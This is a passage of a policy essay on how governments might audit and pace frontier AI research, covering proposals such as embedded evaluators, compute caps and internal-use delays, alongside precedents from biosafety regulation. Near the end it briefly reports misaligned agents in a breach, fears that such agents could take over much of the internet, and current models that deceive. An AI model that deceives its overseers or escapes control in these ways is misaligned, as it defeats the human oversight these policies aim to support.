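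The companies have since agreed to some dates, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December 2026, each must form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each must have minimum internal standards for those controls, and should aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

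The auditor arrives a month before the standards do, which is an odd order. The company also sets those standards itself, so it could make them easy to meet. The schedule doesn't guarantee the auditor any particular access, and nobody outside the company has a legal right to see the findings. Still, having an auditor already in place would make a later law quicker to apply, and the internal team could be useful immediately. That team can watch a model every day, which a visiting auditor can't do, but the people it reports on also decide its budget.

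AB 1 would stop companies from choosing their own evaluators. According to the Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), California would assign "embedded evaluators" to developers that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development. Developers would have to assess models for catastrophic risk before internal use as well as before release. The Office of Emergency Services could issue emergency orders, for instance to contain an incident or make a developer disclose information about it. SB 53 mostly lacks such ways for the regulator to act on evidence of danger.

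According to Mowshowitz, the bill would also lower SB 53's compute threshold to 10^25 FLOP and treat recursive self-improvement as a catastrophic risk. He expects legislators to fix some technical problems in the text. Bauer-Kahan's summary doesn't specify who pays the evaluators, which systems they may access or who reads their reports. The state assigns the evaluators, so they would presumably report to it, but the final text should make this explicit.

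In ARI's plan, government staff would do all the examining at first, because ARI thinks there is no healthy market of private verifiers yet. Once the regulator certified that there were enough capable firms to cover a given risk, such as cyberattacks, the developer would also hire one accredited firm. In the last phase, a second firm, chosen by the government, would take over most of the government's share of the work. The findings would go to the regulator, which would investigate any marked difference between two examiners' results. Only the government could impose a penalty.

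ARI also separates two questions that auditors can easily confuse, which are whether a developer follows its own safety framework and whether that framework is good enough. A developer could comply fully with a framework that is too vague to be adequate. Private firms could eventually help check compliance, but ARI would never delegate the judgment of whether the framework is good enough.

### Licensed private regulators

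Hadfield would give private firms a much bigger role through a "regulatory market", a proposal developed with Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. The government sets outcomes, for instance that a model must not raise the risk of a biological attack above the risk from existing non-AI tools. It then licenses several competing firms, which work out the technical requirements and enforce them on the developers that sign up. The government considers a developer in good standing if the developer's chosen firm does. Findings go first to the firm, but the government can demand whatever data it needs to supervise the firm.

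The closest existing body is probably the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that writes rules for American stockbrokers and can fine or expel them. The Securities and Exchange Commission has to approve its rules. FINRA has no competitors, though, and Hadfield thinks competition is essential. AI needs better methods of testing and monitoring, and firms that compete for customers can raise private money to invent them. They can also pay for expertise that a public agency can't afford on a budget set by politicians.

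One worry is that developers will choose the most lenient firm. Hadfield replies that a firm's market share drops to zero if the government finds that it has missed the required outcomes, and that public regulators are open to capture too. This penalty works if the government can measure the outcomes. With driverless cars, it could count crashes and notice that the cars of one firm's customers crash more often. Biological attacks can't be counted in the same way, so a lax firm could keep its licence for years. To catch it, officials would have to repeat some of its tests, which would take much of the expertise that the market was supposed to provide.

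The market would also be tiny. If three private regulators shared six developers equally, each developer would provide half of its regulator's income and could threaten to switch to another. Hadfield's proposal seems better suited to the many companies that use AI in hiring or medicine than to the few that train frontier models.

ARI takes a stricter view of passing an examination, which under its plan would never give a developer immunity or a presumption against liability. Verifiers could have limited protection from lawsuits while the government was examining the same risks, but would lose it once people relied mainly on their work.

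### What happened when auditors stopped working for the polluter

The best evidence on who should hire an auditor comes from pollution audits of factories in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Many plants there had to hire a private auditor every year to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Each plant chose its auditor, paid the fee and could hire someone else the next time.

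Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test an alternative. They randomly put about half of 473 plants under new rules for two years, while the rest kept hiring their own auditors. Under the new rules, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Other technical staff repeated the measurements at some of the plants. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

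Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (the soot and dust in smoke), when 59 per cent actually did. False readings tended to fall just below the legal limit, a pattern that careless measurement would not easily explain. Auditors working under the new rules were about 80 per cent less likely to report a plant as compliant when it wasn't. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more honestly under the new one, so the main problem was their incentives rather than their skill.

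The plants' average emissions then fell by 0.21 standard deviations, and the dirtiest plants made the largest cuts. Few other studies of auditing can show that more honest reports led to less harm.

The experiment changed several things together, so its results don't show, for example, how much random assignment would achieve without the repeat measurements. It also had advantages that AI regulators lack. Smoke has a legal limit and can be measured with an instrument, and hundreds of plants gave auditors plenty of other work. In AI, two competent, honest teams can disagree about a model's abilities, and a bonus for accuracy requires a true answer to compare with.

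Even so, the result is evidence against any design in which the developer chooses the auditor, pays the fee and can quietly hire someone else next year. The accord has this design, and so do Illinois's audits if developers choose their own auditors. AB 1 removes the developer's choice, but its safeguards are incomplete if the evaluators' pay depends on the company. ARI's plan comes closest to the Gujarat reform. It has a central fund, assigned verifiers in the last phase, and government examiners who still do some of the work and can check a private firm's results.

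ARI adds rotation, limits on staff moving between verifiers and developers, and a cap on the share of a verifier's revenue that can come from one developer. The cap would be hard to meet in such a small industry. A verifier that earned all its income equally from five developers would get 20 per cent from each, so it could meet a lower cap only by finding other customers. ARI would adjust the cap to the size of the market. A simpler protection would be to stop verifiers from selling other services to the companies they check. In 2000, the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work. Congress later created a board to inspect the auditors of listed companies, and ARI uses that board as its model for supervising AI verifiers.

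### Finding people who can do the work

Independent auditors are of little use unless they understand frontier models, and most people who do have worked for a developer or might want to. A long ban on moving between auditing and development jobs would protect independence but shrink an already small pool of qualified auditors. Governments could instead pay auditors more, let people move after a year or so, and bar auditors from examining a former employer.

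California has started to build a profession of AI evaluators. In September 2026, Governor Newsom signed one law that sets standards for independent verification organisations and another that creates a registry of AI evaluators (Johnson, 2026, *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*). That month, more than 200 researchers and evaluators signed a letter supporting standards for independent evaluators. A registry will help a regulator find candidates, but being listed is weak evidence of skill. Trial examinations would be better evidence. For example, a regulator could plant a known fault in a test system and see which teams find it.

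The number of people needed also depends on the design. ARI lists five areas of risk, from chemical and biological weapons to loss of control. Two verifiers for each area would mean ten examinations per developer, or 50 per cycle for five developers. One firm could do several of these, but the total is still a lot of work for such a new field. ARI's slow handover from government to private firms therefore makes sense, if Congress funds enough government examiners at the start.

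### What the auditor gets to see

Regulators can buy a car and crash it, or take a medical device apart, but most of what there is to know about frontier models stays inside the companies, as Hadfield points out. A tester who can only send questions to a model over the internet can't tell whether a safe answer comes from the model's training or from a filter that the company could remove. The tester also can't reach a model that only the company's staff can use.

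To audit research inside an AI company, an auditor needs access to the internal models and the logs of what they did, and the right to question staff in private. Illinois's yearly audits could be thorough and still miss most of what matters, because a developer that adopts a new internal model every two months would use about six between audits. Embedded evaluators have a clear advantage because they can see a model before it starts work and notice when its permissions change. But they can also grow too close to the staff they work with, which is a good reason to rotate them and have a separate team repeat some of their checks.

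Giving evaluators more access also creates a risk, most clearly for the duty to protect weights, because every evaluator who can copy the weights is one more person a spy could bribe. A law can avoid most of this risk by letting evaluators run and inspect a model on the developer's own machines without being able to copy it. Evaluators need only the dummy file for the theft test.

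## Can a law limit how AI research is done and how fast it moves?

A developer can pass every audit and still do research as fast as its chips allow. A direct limit slows the research, even at a careful company. In late July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier developers signed an open letter asking the US government to support tools for "pacing" automated AI development. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) define pacing as controlling when companies build AI above a given level of ability. They belong to the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and say they worked out their first proposals in "the better part of a week". Four months later, two of the mechanisms they favour became the core of a California bill.

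### What SB 27 would require

State Senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, on 7 December 2026. Its sponsors are Attorney General Rob Bonta and two advocacy groups, Encode AI and the Secure AI Project, according to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*.

The bill's thresholds are $1 billion in yearly research spending and a model above 10^25 FLOP. As Lifland and colleagues point out, the spending includes staff pay as well as computing power, but only for research on models above 10^25 FLOP.

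| Provision | Key date | What it would do | Left blank |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Research compute cap | 1 April 2027 | Limits the share of computing power that goes to frontier research | The percentage |
| Internal use delay | 1 April 2027 | Keeps a new model out of the developer's own AI research for a time | The length |
| Monthly public reports | Independent checks from 1 October 2028 | Show how the developer divides its computing power, among other things | |
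| Further state limits | July 2027 | Let the Office of Emergency Services slow progress in other ways | The limits themselves |
| Civil penalties | | Up to $1 million or a share of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, per violation per day | The share of revenue |

The research compute cap counts compute used for training, experiments and running AI agents. The internal use delay runs from the last change to a model's weights. Until the delay ends, the developer may train the model further, evaluate it, sell access to it and use it for safety and security. The developer may not use the model to automate frontier research, or use its output to materially improve the developer's designs or training methods.

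Suppose the legislature sets the delay at 60 days and a developer finishes a model on 1 May. Its researchers can start using the model on 30 June. If the developer adjusts the weights on 15 June, researchers must wait until 14 August to use the adjusted version, but they can still use the original from 30 June if the developer keeps a copy. A company that now updates its internal model every week would probably switch to a few fixed versions, which would also be easier to test.

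The monthly reports would show how much computing power the company uses for reducing risks, for research and for serving customers. They would also describe what the company's models can do and include the results of employee surveys, including on how much the models speed up staff's work.

The Office of Emergency Services could also set a minimum amount of computing power for safety. Mowshowitz thinks the bill might allow absolute limits on capability too. The office would adjust the caps every quarter, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026). That would give a state agency wide discretion over a large industry, but a percentage fixed in the statute might be wrong within months.

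The dates are ambitious. White reports in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* that the legislative session doesn't begin in earnest until 4 January 2027. California statutes normally take effect on 1 January of the year after they pass, so an April start would need an urgency clause, which requires a two-thirds vote in both houses.

### A company with 100 units of computing power

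Suppose a developer has 100 units of computing power and uses 60 for frontier research and 40 for serving customers. If the legislature caps frontier research at 40 per cent of computing power, the developer must move 20 units out of research. It could use them to answer customers' questions or to run software that monitors for misuse.

It could also comply without cutting any research. If it rented another 50 units and used them all for customers, it would have 150 units, and its 60 units of research would be exactly 40 per cent. If its total later grew to 200, the cap would allow 80 units of research, more than before the law. A percentage cap slows research compared with what the company would otherwise have done, but it doesn't stop research from growing. Mowshowitz reports that an OpenAI employee who posts as Roon has mixed feelings about the bill because it uses percentage caps.

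The reported share also depends on how the developer counts. SB 27 measures the share in operations, but Lifland and colleagues object that each developer may choose how to count them. Chips can calculate with numbers of different precision, and halving the bits in each number roughly doubles the operations a chip can do per second. Companies can often serve customers at lower precision than they use in training.

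If research runs at 16 bits and customer service at 8, a simple count of operations gives 60 for research and 80 for customer service. The reported research share falls from 60 to 43 per cent, and the developer has to move only about 3 units instead of 20 to meet the cap. If customer service runs at 4 bits, the counts are 60 and 160, and the research share is 27 per cent. The developer would then be well under the cap without moving anything, and could legally raise its research to about 72 units.

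A developer with several types of chip can also use the ones that score highest on its chosen measure to serve customers. Lifland and colleagues think this makes the rule easy to game, and also unfair, because companies with fewer types of chip can't do it to the same extent.

The law could fix this by specifying one unit for everyone. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that companies log every job on their chips and convert the hours into hours on a standard chip, such as Nvidia's H100. The developer in the example would then report about 60 per cent whatever precision it used. The regulator should set the conversion rates, because otherwise the dispute over how to count operations would shift to how to convert chip hours.

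Someone must also decide which jobs are research. Larsen and Dean would count any job that makes models more capable, even if it also makes them safer, and they admit there are many edge cases. A broad definition makes it harder to disguise capabilities research as safety work, but it also forces some safety research to compete with ordinary research for space under the cap. In a longer version of the proposal, Dean and Larsen suggest that each report describe perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects that the company had classed as not improving capabilities. They think extra auditing could keep the error to about 6 per cent even if companies tried to cheat.

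### Closing the loopholes

Lifland and colleagues object mainly that neither limit applies to models trained with less than 10^25 FLOP. Training methods improve so quickly that a new model just below that threshold can probably already outperform the older, larger models that developers could still use under a delay of several months. A developer could therefore keep automating its research with a series of small models.

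They recommend removing or revising the exemption. Removing it would cause problems, because researchers change the weights of tiny experimental models all day, and each change would start a new delay. A better version would apply the delay to a model of any size if it outperforms the best model that the developer may already use for research. This would require testing capability, which is harder than counting operations. The cap is easier to fix, since it could cover all of a company's AI research regardless of model size. The $1 billion test needs the same change, or a company could avoid the limits altogether by shifting its spending to smaller models.

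Research could also move to other companies. A start-up could use a developer's model for AI research on the day it was released, while the developer's own staff had to wait. The start-up's work wouldn't count towards the developer's cap. Lifland and colleagues worry that the results would then reach the developer.

One remedy would treat research as the developer's own if the developer pays for it, licenses it or buys the company that did it. This wouldn't cover discoveries that the start-up published. A stricter remedy would extend the delay to customers who use the model for AI research. The developer would have to enforce this through its terms of service and by monitoring use, which would be difficult because AI research looks much like ordinary programming.

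Independent verification would start 18 months after the cap, and until then the regulator would have no power to audit. The legislature could bring the date forward, but there may not be enough qualified verifiers by April 2027. It would be more realistic to let the state inspect records immediately and require developers to keep complete logs from the first day. Verifiers starting in 2028 could then check the earlier reports, so a company that lied in 2027 would still risk being caught.

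The wording of the delay is also somewhat vague. If an engineer reads a new model's answer to a customer and gets an idea for a training method, it is unclear whether the company has used the model's output to make a material improvement. The bill could add a rule that is easier to check, such as blocking research staff's accounts from accessing the model until the delay ends.

### How much time would the limits buy?

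Lifland and colleagues think SB 27 could gain "quite optimistically, a year or so". Nobody can make a firm estimate while the percentage and the length of the delay are blank, but the AI Futures Project has modelled similar measures.

| Measure | Estimated delay | What it delays |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's pause of at least six weeks before its next main training run | 2 to 3 days | Dangerous capabilities |
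| 14-day internal use delay | About 2 weeks | Full automation of AI research |
| | About 4 weeks | Automation of nearly all white-collar work |
| 60 to 90-day internal use delay | About 2 months | Full automation of AI research |
| | 3.5 to 5 months | Automation of nearly all white-collar work |
| 15 per cent research compute cap | About a year | The "intelligence explosion", a rapid acceleration driven by automated research |

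The first five estimates are medians from Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. The range around the 60 to 90-day figures is wide. These figures assume that the delay starts in January 2027 and applies to every small model improvement, which Lifland calls generous. The 14-day figures assume that companies keep the delay throughout the period of rapid automation.

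Larsen and Dean made the estimate for the cap, which they call rough, and they also assume a January 2027 start. In their example, a company spends 64 per cent of its computing power on research into capabilities, so a 15 per cent cap would force it to redirect about three-quarters of that share. The 40 per cent cap in the earlier example would presumably gain much less time.

Delaying internal use of a new AI model has a modest effect because researchers can keep using the previous one, which is only slightly worse. Gould and Bostock (2026) make this point in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, after running the project's model themselves. They estimate that the 60-day wait would postpone superintelligence by 126 days. The postponement is longer than the wait because slower research produces the next AI model later, and that model has to wait too. Their result isn't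 independent confirmation, since any mistake in the project's model would affect both sets of estimates.

The forecasts behind the model matter as much as the policies. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) predicted that 2027 would probably bring an AI system so good at research that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than do without it. The forecast relied partly on METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, mostly because of AI, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. If the true figure is near 1.3, AI is contributing much less to research, and keeping the newest AI model away from researchers would slow them less.

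If the forecasts are right, SB 27 may take effect too late. Daniel Kokotajlo, who expects the fastest progress in the group, gives a median date of May 2027 for such a researcher, a month after the limits would begin. Lifland and colleagues therefore list "too little slowdown, too late" as their other main concern.

A cap reduces experiments immediately, while a delay matters more once AI does most of the research, because it then holds back most of the workforce. For this reason, elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, would combine them, as SB 27 does.

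### Anthropic's six weeks

Anthropic postponed the main training run of its next model from November to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

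Lifland's estimate of two to three days is consistent with the six-week pause because the two figures measure different things. The company delayed one training run by six weeks, but its researchers kept testing ideas that would make that run and later ones more effective. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect, but even a week would be far shorter than the pause.

A law that limits large training runs therefore does little to slow progress if it leaves experiments alone. But if Anthropic used its six-week pause to make the weights much harder to steal, the pause also had a benefit that doesn't depend on the three-day delay in progress.

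Lifland expects Anthropic's 14-day delay on internal use to have a larger effect on the pace of research if it stays in place. Amodei has proposed that a law start with 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend.

### Limiting what models can do

SB 27's main limits apply to what developers put into research. A law could instead limit how capable the resulting models can be, and that limit would still work if better methods let companies build more capable models with the same chips.

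OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limits of this kind in an essay on 22 November. Developers would agree not to train models beyond a certain level until they could monitor them well enough. The level would be defined by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text after its main training run and before later refinement. A model with a perplexity of 2 is, on average, as uncertain about the next fragment of text as someone choosing between two equally likely options. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, which they call loss.

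*OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (The Rupture Brief, 2026) reports that OpenAI's loss was about 0.99 at GPT-3.5 and that its models began solving open mathematical problems once loss reached about 0.76. If loss is calculated with natural logarithms, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1. Because the change is small, a law based on loss would have to measure it precisely.

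*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, called for agreed limits on how intelligent superintelligent systems may become, with safeguards in place before each increase. Neither OpenAI essay provides for outside checks.

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He welcomed the data and published Anthropic's own loss figures, but argued that a limit based on loss would have serious drawbacks. Loss does not measure the effect of reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward a model for good answers. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both have a loss of about 0.904, but on Anthropic's internal index of capability GPT-4o scores 127 and o1 scores 142.5. If a limit covered only the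 main training run, companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan warns "may be a more dangerous path".

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, found that openly released reasoning models with the same perplexity still improved about 52 per cent as fast as the best open models overall (95 per cent confidence interval 35 to 75 per cent). If the same holds for the leading companies, a perplexity limit would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure it does, and companies under a limit would have a stronger reason to improve the later stages.

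Each company also measures loss on its own private code, so OpenAI's 0.76 and Anthropic's 0.76 aren't comparable. A regulator could solve this by testing every model on the same secret collection of text and code. It would have to measure loss per character, because companies split text into fragments differently. Even then, perplexity would work better as one of several measures than as the only limit. A METR employee quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) doubts that perplexity is exactly the right measure but considers it much better than compute alone, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently.

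The draft SAFE AI Act would instead let CAISI enforce limits on how fast developers increase AI capabilities. Under such limits, companies can reach any level of capability as long as they do so gradually, which gives them and the government time to find problems at each step.

If the limit were 10 points a year on Anthropic's index (an invented figure), the 15.5-point step from GPT-4o to o1, both released by OpenAI in 2024, would have broken it. A developer can't know a model's exact score until it has trained the model, so the law would have to specify what happens to a model that turns out too capable. The developer might have to lock it away until the limit allowed its score, about 19 months after GPT-4o in this case. Someone could steal the weights in the meantime, and a developer might be tempted to test the model badly to lower its score. SAFE's 18-month start-up period would also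 end after the date when the AI Futures Project expects AI research to be fully automated.

### Stopping some research altogether

California legislators also introduced SB 11, which Mowshowitz describes as an outright moratorium. It seems to be the temporary moratorium on self-improving AI that KTVU reported as part of the package.

A moratorium is easier to inspect for than a cap, because an inspector who finds the forbidden activity has found a breach and doesn't need to calculate any percentages. But the forbidden activity is hard to define. Amodei, quoted by Lifland, points out that AI companies have for years used models to speed up calculations on their chips and to write code for filtering data. At the other extreme, a model builds its successor without any human involvement or understanding. A ban on every use of AI in AI research would prohibit ordinary programming tools, while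 a company could avoid a ban on only the extreme case by having one employee approve each step without reading it.

A workable definition could list specific actions, such as letting a model choose and launch training runs that no person has reviewed. A law that imposes a temporary ban must also say when the ban ends. If it ends on a fixed date, companies can stockpile chips and plans during the ban and resume at full speed when it expires. If it ends only when developers meet a safety standard, the legislature has to write that standard, and the ban could last indefinitely if nobody knows how to meet it.

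The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants to stop work towards superintelligence, proposes the strictest limits. Under its draft international agreement, published in November 2025, a coalition led by the United States and China would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of SB 27's threshold. The agreement would also ban research that advances towards superintelligence or makes violations harder to detect.

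The ban on research follows from the limit on training. If better methods tripled each year what developers could get from an operation, then after two years a run of 10^24 FLOP would achieve what once took 9 × 10^24. The countries could keep lowering the threshold, but eventually it would cover ordinary computers. MIRI would therefore restrict the search for better methods, even in small experiments. That would close the gap below SB 27's threshold, but inspectors can't detect new methods by counting chips. They would have to question researchers and depend on informants, and the ban might also restrict what scientists publish.

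### Would slower research be safer?

The best argument for slowing down is that safety work takes time and researchers now have models worth studying. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, thinks the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense because the models of the time couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive people in any significant way, so researchers would have had few dangerous faults to study. Current models do show such faults, and an extra year or two could go into understanding and correcting them before models become much more capable.

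The agents in the Hugging Face breach did little damage, but Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months an equally misaligned group of agents could take over much of the internet. If capabilities grow faster than developers can correct such behaviour, each generation of models can do more harm with the same fault. Automated research makes this worse, because a faulty model can help design the next one before anyone has diagnosed the fault.

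The best argument against a delay is that it would postpone a dangerous system without making it safer. Lifland doubts that a year or two of work would make superintelligent AI safe, and thinks it would take many years. If he is right, the four months that a 60-day delay might gain would achieve little by themselves. Less careful developers would also catch up in that time. Amodei, who supports slowing down, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that a complete stop is "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He estimates that American models rarely lead Chinese ones by more than 6 to 12 months.

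Slowing research could also make progress less even. A company that moved 20 units of computing power from research to customers would earn more money, which it could spend on more chips. When the cap ended, it could switch all its chips to research at once and make a larger jump than it would have made without the law. Slower research could also hold back safety work, because safety researchers need capable models to study and to help them find faults.

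Some of these objections have answers. Lifland and colleagues argued in August that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, because the Chinese companies would have weaker models to learn from and less advanced methods to steal. They disagree with Amodei mainly about how long a slowdown has to last. The AI Futures Project would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate with China, while Amodei wants to slow it without stopping.

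The disagreement depends on how much safety work would achieve during a delay and how much the delay would raise a rival's chance of getting there first, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the leading developer's first superintelligent system would carry a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe and a rival's would carry 20 per cent. If the rival has a 10 per cent chance of getting there first, the overall risk is 11 per cent. Now suppose a law delays the leader by four months, and each extra year of safety work cuts the leader's risk by a third. Four months would reduce the leader's risk from 10 to about 8.7 per cent, so the law would lower the overall risk as long as the rival's chance of getting there first stayed below about 20 per cent. If safety work achieved nothing in those months, any increase in the rival's chance would raise the overall risk.

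This is a reason to prefer limits that make companies use the time well. An internal use delay does this better than a cap, because it gives testers a fixed period to find faults before a model can pass them on to its successors. But SB 27 permits a developer to evaluate the model during the delay without requiring it. AB 1 would require a risk assessment before internal use, so the two bills would work better together than SB 27 would alone. The Office of Emergency Services could also use its power to set a minimum for safety computing, so that some of the 20 units the company takes out of research go to making its models safer rather than serving more customers.

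## What happened when governments regulated other risky research?

No law has yet slowed AI research, so estimates of what a cap or a delay would achieve are forecasts. Governments have regulated dangerous or controversial biological research since the 1970s, and some of those rules are old enough to judge by their results.

| Rule | Who must comply | Required conduct | Proof of compliance | Evidence on risk |
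| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US guidelines on recombinant DNA, from 1976 | Researchers with federal grants | Contain each experiment according to its supposed danger | Review by local committees and the funder | The danger turned out smaller than scientists had feared |
| US policies on making pathogens more dangerous, from 2014 | Researchers with federal grants | Stop some experiments and submit others for review | Mostly researchers' own assessments, with audits under the 2026 policy | No measurements |
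| UK law on embryo research, from 1990 | Everyone | Get a licence and stop by day 14 | Dated records and inspections | Stopping is itself the aim |
| US controls on access to pathogens, strengthened in 2001 and 2002 | Anyone who holds a listed pathogen or toxin | Register, secure the material and screen staff | Inspections, FBI checks and incident reports | No reported thefts in the published figures, but no earlier figures to compare |

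### Recombinant DNA

Recombinant DNA techniques join genes from different organisms, for instance by putting a virus's genes into a bacterium. In 1974 leading researchers asked their colleagues to postpone some of these experiments, because nobody knew whether a gut bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus could spread cancer. In February 1975 about 140 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California. They agreed on provisional rules and decided to put off the most worrying experiments. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, then wrote its own guidelines. It released them on 23 June 1976 to govern the research it supported, according to NIH's *The Patenting of Recombinant DNA Research Inventions Developed Under DHEW Support* (1977).

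The guidelines assigned each type of experiment a level of physical containment, from an ordinary laboratory bench to a sealed room with an airlock. For many experiments, they also required weakened bacteria that could barely survive outside the laboratory. They banned a few experiments, including the deliberate release of altered organisms.

Researchers who broke the rules could lose their grants. In 1980 Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, tried an early form of gene therapy on two patients, in Israel and Italy, without his university's approval. NIH withdrew some of his funding.

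Companies didn't need NIH's money, so its guidelines didn't bind them. Congress considered several bills to change that but passed none. Johnson (1982) reports in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* that most industries still followed the guidelines voluntarily. They had some reason to, because a careless company could have provoked more local laws like the one in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The city had halted the riskier experiments for several months in 1976 and then made the guidelines binding on everyone there.

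Meanwhile, researchers tested the danger. One team put the DNA of polyoma, a virus that causes tumours in mice, into laboratory bacteria and gave the bacteria to mice. The bacteria were far less infectious than the virus itself. Other work suggested that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* survives poorly in the human gut. NIH relaxed the guidelines in December 1978, after what *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*, by Fredrickson, who directed NIH, calls a long struggle. By the early 1980s most experiments no longer needed NIH's approval, and Talbot still described the risks as hypothetical in *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*.

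The estimated risk fell because people studied it, and there is no evidence that the guidelines prevented an accident. This history is therefore better evidence that scientists can correct an overestimate of risk than that they can regulate themselves, although Baskin, Gatter and colleagues (2016) see it as a sign of self-regulation in *Self-Regulation of Science*. The guidelines were still a reasonable precaution. Some experiments were delayed by a couple of years, which would have been a small sacrifice if the fears had proved right, and NIH could loosen the rules without asking Congress.

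AI developers can't rely on safety evidence for as long as biologists could. The laboratory strain of *E. coli* was much the same organism in 1978 as in 1976, so reassuring results from an experiment still applied two years later. A test of one frontier model is much weaker evidence about its successor.

### Making pathogens more dangerous

In October 2014, after accidents at federal laboratories, the US government paused new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more contagious in mammals. This is one kind of "gain-of-function" research, which gives an organism new abilities. In 2017 the government replaced the pause with a review framework, under which a government committee had to assess the riskiest proposals before they could get funding. The committee saw only a handful, partly because the funding agency first had to decide that a proposal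 fell within the framework's definition.

The Biden administration published a broader policy in 2024, which took effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump had signed an executive order directing officials to revise or replace it and suspending federal funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research in the meantime. The United States Government (2026) issued the replacement, its Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research, on 20 July 2026.

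Under this policy, federal agencies may not fund an experiment if it is likely enough to produce one of seven outcomes and could cause "significant negative societal consequences". The outcomes include making a pathogen spread more easily and changing the range of hosts it infects. If an experiment only might meet these criteria, an independent body reviews it first.

The seven outcomes are very broad. For example, vaccine makers adapt influenza viruses to grow in hens' eggs, which arguably alters the range of hosts. The policy states that it doesn't prohibit the development of essential medical products, but a university that studies how such adaptations arise has less assurance. Whether its experiments are forbidden depends almost entirely on the second test. A footnote adds that any contribution to medical countermeasures should be weighed against the possible harm, so a scientist may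 have to compare an experiment's benefits and harms to find out whether it is allowed.

Two experts who disagree about how strict the rules should be have both criticised this wording. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted tighter rules, thinks the policy could prove too loose or too strict. The biosecurity specialist Gigi Gronvall thinks it is meant to discourage all research on infectious disease. Both comments appear in *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Huxiu (虎嗅网). The article adds that the 2025 order had suspended 40 projects and that about half of them concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. The American Society for Microbiology made a similar complaint about broad categories, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*.

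The government describes the change as a move from lists to a "risk-based approach". This helps because a list can't include an organism that nobody has made yet. But Schuett and colleagues recommend the opposite order for AI, with rules that start out general and become more specific with experience.

The policy is stricter about proof. For every federal grant proposal, researchers must state in writing whether it meets the definition, and their institution must confirm the answer. Each year the review body may audit up to a quarter of the statements that a proposal falls outside the definition. At the maximum rate, a laboratory that made four false statements would have a 68 per cent chance of being audited at least once. Violators can lose their current funding and be barred from federal life sciences funding for up to five years. Because a researcher's violation may count as the employer's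 too, universities have a strong reason to check the statements.

Penalties of this kind can take years to impose. A grant to EcoHealth Alliance, a non-profit that paid for coronavirus research in Wuhan, required it to report any engineered virus that grew more than ten times as much as the original. Even with this numerical limit, officials depended on EcoHealth to report when a virus passed it. In 2021 NIH accused EcoHealth of failing to report such a result promptly, which EcoHealth disputed. In January 2025, long after the experiments, the government barred it from federal funding for five years.

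Privately funded research remains the largest gap. Earlier policies didn't cover research without federal funding, as the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* points out. The 2026 policy requires institutions with federal life-science funding to report dangerous work they fund from other sources. It only "strongly" encourages everyone else to adopt similar oversight, and it states that stopping all such research would take a statute. A company with its own money could therefore do an experiment that no federal agency may fund, unless another law forbids it. In most cases, the policy also doesn't cover purely computational work, even when someone uses it to design a new pathogen.

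Nobody can tell whether these policies have reduced the chance of a laboratory-made pandemic. Such an event is so rare that a few years without one are little evidence that the policies work. The government has also changed its approach repeatedly since 2014, and the 2024 policy was in force for little more than a year.

### The 14-day limit

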